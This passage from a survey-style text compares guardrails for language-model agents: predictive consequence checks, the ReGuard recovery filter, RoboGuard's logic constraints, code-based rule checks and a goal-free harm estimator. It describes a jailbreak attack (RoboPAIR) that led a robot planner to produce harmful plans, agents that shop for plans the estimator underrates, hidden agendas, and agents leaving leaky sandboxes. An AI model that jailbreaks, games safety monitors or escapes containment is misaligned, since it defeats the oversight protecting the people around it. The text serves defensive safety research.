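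## Language-model agents guarded by predicted consequences

Some developers try to combine a language model's flexibility with a planner's ability to score consequences. The language model proposes an action, such as a command to a robot or a change to a database, and separate software checks it before it takes effect. Some checks predict the action's consequences, and others test the action against explicit rules. This setup resembles the safety filters that control engineers put between a planner and its motors.

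### Adding predictions to an agent

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent acted without outside predictions. In the advisory version, it could query a world model for the likely consequences of a proposed action, and was free to ignore the prediction. In the enforced version, a guard checked each eligible action and blocked those with a predicted risk. After a block, the agent had to propose another action, which the guard also checked.

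The world model here was a language model that described consequences in words, and in the main tests the same model also chose the actions. Suppose an agent is about to publish a report that still contains private names. With an advisory prediction, the agent might get a warning to remove them but could still publish the report, whereas an enforced prediction would block the report until a revised version passed.

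The researchers tested four language models on simulated office work with rules about which tools, files and information the agent could use. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Language model | Safety, no predictions | Safety, advisory | Safety, enforced | Completion, no predictions | Completion, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
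| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Enforcement raised every safety score, but three of the four models completed less of their work. Advice had no consistent effect. Differences of about 2 points probably mean little, because Qwen's score without predictions ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three sets of tests.

Enforcement did worse on simulated household tasks. The share of runs in which the agent finished the task and was confirmed safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three models. The way runs were counted may explain some of the decline, since a run whose safety nobody could determine counts as unconfirmed. Excluding those runs, GPT-5.6-Terra improved slightly, from 29% to 32%. Enforcement also multiplied token use per task by 6.3 on office tasks and 3.2 on household tasks.

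Agents often reacted to predictions without becoming safer. In the office tests, they asked for a prediction in 25% to 47% of tasks and changed their next action about nine times in ten after receiving it. But the recorded rate of switching from an unsafe action to a safe one was at most 20%, and it was zero for GPT-5.6-Terra. In one run, an agent took a prediction of zero risk as confirmation and published without checking further.

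### Reliability of the predictions

Zhao and colleagues measured the predictions separately, using recorded runs. They gave seven models the history up to some point and the next action, and asked whether that action, or an action up to five steps later, would break a rule. Several models missed many more violations at later steps, although their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Accuracy is a poor measure here because violations are uncommon. If 5 actions in 100 break a rule, a model that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time.

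This test is harder than the one a planner's world model faces. A planner supplies the whole sequence of actions, so the world model only has to predict their results. In the recorded runs, the predictor also had to predict what the agent would do next. The poor results at later steps are therefore more relevant to forecasting an agent's behaviour than to premise 4, which concerns the predicted outcome of a chosen plan.

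The researchers also altered the enforced predictions given to Qwen. When they replaced each explanation with irrelevant text but kept the verdict to allow or block, the safety score rose by 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5 points. This suggests the safety gain came from the blocking, while the explanations helped the agent find another way to finish the task. When they also reversed the verdicts, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. A safety score means little without a completion score, because an agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules.

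In another test, the guard ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported the actual result. Safety was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and completion was 78.3. Correct information about single actions was not enough to ensure safety, because a harmless action can still lead towards a later violation, and the copy revealed only the harms its safety checks covered. So premise 4 can hold for the next step while premises 3 and 5 fail.

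### Recovering instead of refusing

Blocking an action helps only if doing nothing is safe. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) designed ReGuard, a guardrail that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. Like Nakamura and colleagues, they apply reachability analysis to a latent state, but theirs encodes recent text descriptions and actions with a language model, whereas Nakamura and colleagues used camera images. The safe set is a set of these language-model encodings.

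Designers define failure by a margin $\ell$ measured in the world, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. ReGuard learns a value $Q$ for each action $a$ in latent state $z$:

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s'),\; \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Big\}.$$

Here $s'$ and $z'$ are the real and latent states after the action. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, $Q$ is roughly the smallest margin the agent will ever have, provided it acts as safely as possible from then on. When $Q$ is positive, the agent executes the language model's action. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces it with its own recovery action.

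The factor $\gamma$ makes learning converge, but it also makes $Q$ somewhat optimistic. Suppose an action leaves a car 3 metres from an obstacle, and the best next action has a value of −0.5 because a crash is now unavoidable. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $Q$ is −0.15 and ReGuard intervenes, but with $\gamma = 0.8$, $Q$ is 0.2 and ReGuard allows the action.

Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, with about a billion parameters, to steer a simulated car from a written description of the road. The model reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A controller trained the same way but given the car's exact position succeeded in 85.2%, so working from text lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training for the task, succeeded in 39.5%. This result is weak evidence about how well newer models or more careful reasoning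 would do.

ReGuard was then tested as a filter on other language models and compared with a classifier that stopped the run when the next action would cause a crash. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation let it halt a moving car instantly, and it did not help the car reach its goal more often. Adding a separately trained recovery policy barely improved this, because the classifier looked only one action ahead and often gave its warning when a crash was already unavoidable, as with the car that braked too late. ReGuard learns when to intervene together with how to recover, so it can intervene while recovery is still possible.

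ReGuard still predicted safety too often, identifying only 56% of the actions from which its recovery policy would fail to keep the car safe.

The other tests give weaker support. In an online shop, an agent had to bring a cart below $50 before checkout while removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the untrained version of the same model, but GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without any guardrail. In another test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver and cut the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. However, ReGuard was given the correct manoeuvre, so this test measured how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could find the safe action.

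The method needs a simulator that detects failures reliably, and each trained guardrail covers one definition of failure. A collision or an overspent budget is easy to detect in a simulator, but it would be hard to detect that an agent had misled someone.

### Turning rules into logic on a map

A designer may know a general rule without knowing where the robot will have to apply it. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) describes RoboGuard, which works out how the rule applies to the robot's surroundings from a map that the robot builds as it moves. The map lists the regions the robot can enter, the objects in each region and the paths between regions.

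One language model plans the robot's task. Another receives the map, a list of the robot's possible actions and general rules such as "do not harm humans". It writes conditions in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, never or eventually. If the map shows a person in region 2, for example, the rule against harm might become

$$\square\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region 2}),$$

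where $\square$ means "at every step" and $\neg$ means "not". The model that writes these conditions never sees the user's request, so a malicious prompt cannot reach it directly.

Ordinary software then combines the conditions into a *finite-state machine*, a diagram of permitted situations and the actions that lead from one to another. The software traces the proposed plan through the diagram, action by action. If the plan ends in a permitted situation, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the software substitutes a plan that meets the conditions. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the conditions, whatever the planning model proposed. The guarantee is relative to a model and a specification, and the system, unlike LeCun's design, includes a verifier.

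The tests of RoboGuard covered seven kinds of harmful request, including hitting a person, blocking an emergency exit and finding the worst place to set off a bomb. Each attack method had 210 trials on simulated maps. The planning model, GPT-4o, nearly always refused direct requests, but an automated attack called RoboPAIR got it to produce a harmful plan in 92.3% of trials. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, and the robot still completed all its safe tasks. When the attacker could see the map and RoboGuard's internal conditions and adapt to them, the attack produced harmful plans in 5.2% of trials.

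On a real wheeled robot, the RoboPAIR attack succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. Even if the trials were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 8% with RoboGuard.

Since the software enforces whatever conditions it receives, the remaining failures came from missing or wrong conditions. In some trials, RoboGuard had to infer that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of tests, removing the language model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%. The proof therefore settles premise 2 for this planner, but premise 5 is still difficult to satisfy because a language model has to interpret the rule.

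Premise 4 now depends on the robot's map. When a user told the real robot to find a person and run into them, RoboGuard at first allowed it to explore because the map contained no people. RoboGuard added a condition once the robot had detected someone, but this would not have protected a person the cameras missed. Ravichandran and colleagues also note that this kind of logic may not suit cases where safety depends critically on the robot's dynamics, such as how quickly it can stop.

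### Which requirements can become code

RoboGuard still needs a language model to apply its rules to a scene, but programmers can often skip that step in business software. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studies *symbolic guardrails*, which are checks written as ordinary code. For instance, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, the software can confirm that the ticket belongs to the customer and that the flight has not departed.

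A review of 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security found that 85% included no requirement precise enough to verify. The review then sorted the requirements for three specialised agents into those that code could enforce and those it could not.

| Agent | Requirements enforceable by code |
|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 |
| Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 |
| Assistant for medical records | 34 of 57 |

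The total is 93 of 126, or 74%. Nearly all of the 93 needed only a simple check, such as validating the inputs to a tool or asking the user to confirm. The medical figure is less certain than the others because language models wrote those requirements.

The rest needed judgement. Some concerned tone, and others forbade invented information or prescribed the order of a conversation. Others relied on common sense, such as a rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Programmers could replace that rule with a check for the word "compensation", but the check would wrongly block a customer who asks for "money back for the delay".

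Hong and colleagues next ran the agents with and without the guardrails. In both cases the agents' instructions contained all the rules.

| Agent and language model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
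| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With guardrails, violations of the coded rules fell to zero by construction. The researchers coded only 23 of the 34 enforceable medical rules, so this result doesn't cover the other 11. Improvements in task completion were statistically significant for the car and medical agents, but those for the airline agent could be due to chance.

Blocking actions helped these agents finish, although it had slowed down most of Zhao and colleagues' agents. Hong and colleagues suggest that it helped because a blocked agent received an exact reason and could try a permitted alternative. A learned predictor also raises false alarms, and its explanation may be wrong. Code has an advantage here because the exact effect of cancelling a ticket is already known and doesn't have to be learned.

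This advantage shrinks as agents become able to do more. All five benchmarks with verifiable rules for the whole agent covered specialised agents with a short list of tools, and an agent that can write and run its own programs has no such list.

### Estimating harm with a system that has no goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking general-purpose agents with a *Scientist AI*, which would estimate the probability of harm. A Scientist AI is a system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own. One part would generate theories of how the world works, each with a probability. The other would use these theories to answer questions about what is likely to happen.

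As a guardrail, the system would consider every plausible reading of a safety rule and block action $a$ if

$$\Pr(a \text{ violates at least one plausible reading}) > \tau,$$

where people set the threshold $\tau$. Suppose the rule is to keep a safe distance from people, and this could plausibly mean half a metre or a whole metre. A robot's route that passes someone at 0.8 metres satisfies the weaker reading and violates the stricter one, so the system would reject it. A guardrail cost with a fixed half-metre limit would return zero.

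In LeCun's proposal, a guardrail cost is part of the agent's own objective, so a valuable enough task can outweigh it. The Scientist AI would judge harm separately from the agent and would gain nothing from approving a plan. With a threshold of 1%, it would block an action with a 2% risk of harm however valuable the task was. Bengio and colleagues want to train it on fixed data to estimate the single correct probability for each question, so they expect more computing power to make it more accurate and therefore safer.

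Even with this separation, an agent that can submit plans until one passes will tend to find plans whose risk the estimator underestimates. Designers would have to limit the number of attempts or treat repeated rejections as a warning. They would also need a safe response to a rejection. Bengio and colleagues suggest a simpler backup system, as do Dalrymple and colleagues.

The estimator must also stay free of goals. A system that only answers questions can still influence the world because people act on its answers. For example, an election forecast could change the result. Bengio and colleagues would therefore give the system no memory between questions and ask it about imagined worlds in which its answer has no effect.

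They also argue that training would favour theories without a hidden agenda, because such an agenda makes a theory longer. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's initial probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. A real network would only approximate this ideal calculation, and they acknowledge that the threat of hidden agendas needs more research. They don't claim that the guardrail would guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals. In the short term they would adapt existing language models for the job, but they describe these as not perfectly reliable, and Zhao and colleagues' results support that caution.

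### LeCun's view of the 2026 incidents

LeCun sees much less need for such a system. In the interview Forlini published on 1 October 2026, LeCun blamed that year's agent incidents on leaky sandboxes and said the agents had only done what they were asked to do.

If he is right, the incidents bear most directly on premise 5, because the assigned task did not rule out the harm. A planner with the same task would have needed a guardrail cost for unauthorised access, and a world model that could predict when a series of ordinary-looking commands would end in a break-in (premise 4).

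The leaks concern a different kind of protection, the sandbox. A sandbox is a symbolic guardrail with a simple rule, such as allowing no connection to outside computers, and its guarantee holds only if the software enforces that rule on every route out. A planner must meet a similar requirement, Premise 1, because a guardrail cost cannot stop an action that it never scores. As LeCun says, better sandboxes might well have prevented the incidents, but that does not support his architecture, because a planner could have escaped through the same gaps.

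The incidents provide little evidence about premises 2 and 3, because these agents did not choose their actions by minimising an explicit cost over predicted states. The incidents are relevant to premise 6 in practice, because even an agent that would accept correction can do harm before anyone notices that it has left its sandbox.

LeCun explains the incidents mainly as failures of computer security, whereas critics of his guardrails, such as Byrnes, worry more about an agent's goals. An OpenAI safety researcher sees a wide divide between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers and wants the two groups to bridge it (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps*). Developers who test guardrails by trial and error, as LeCun recommends, would need both kinds of expertise.
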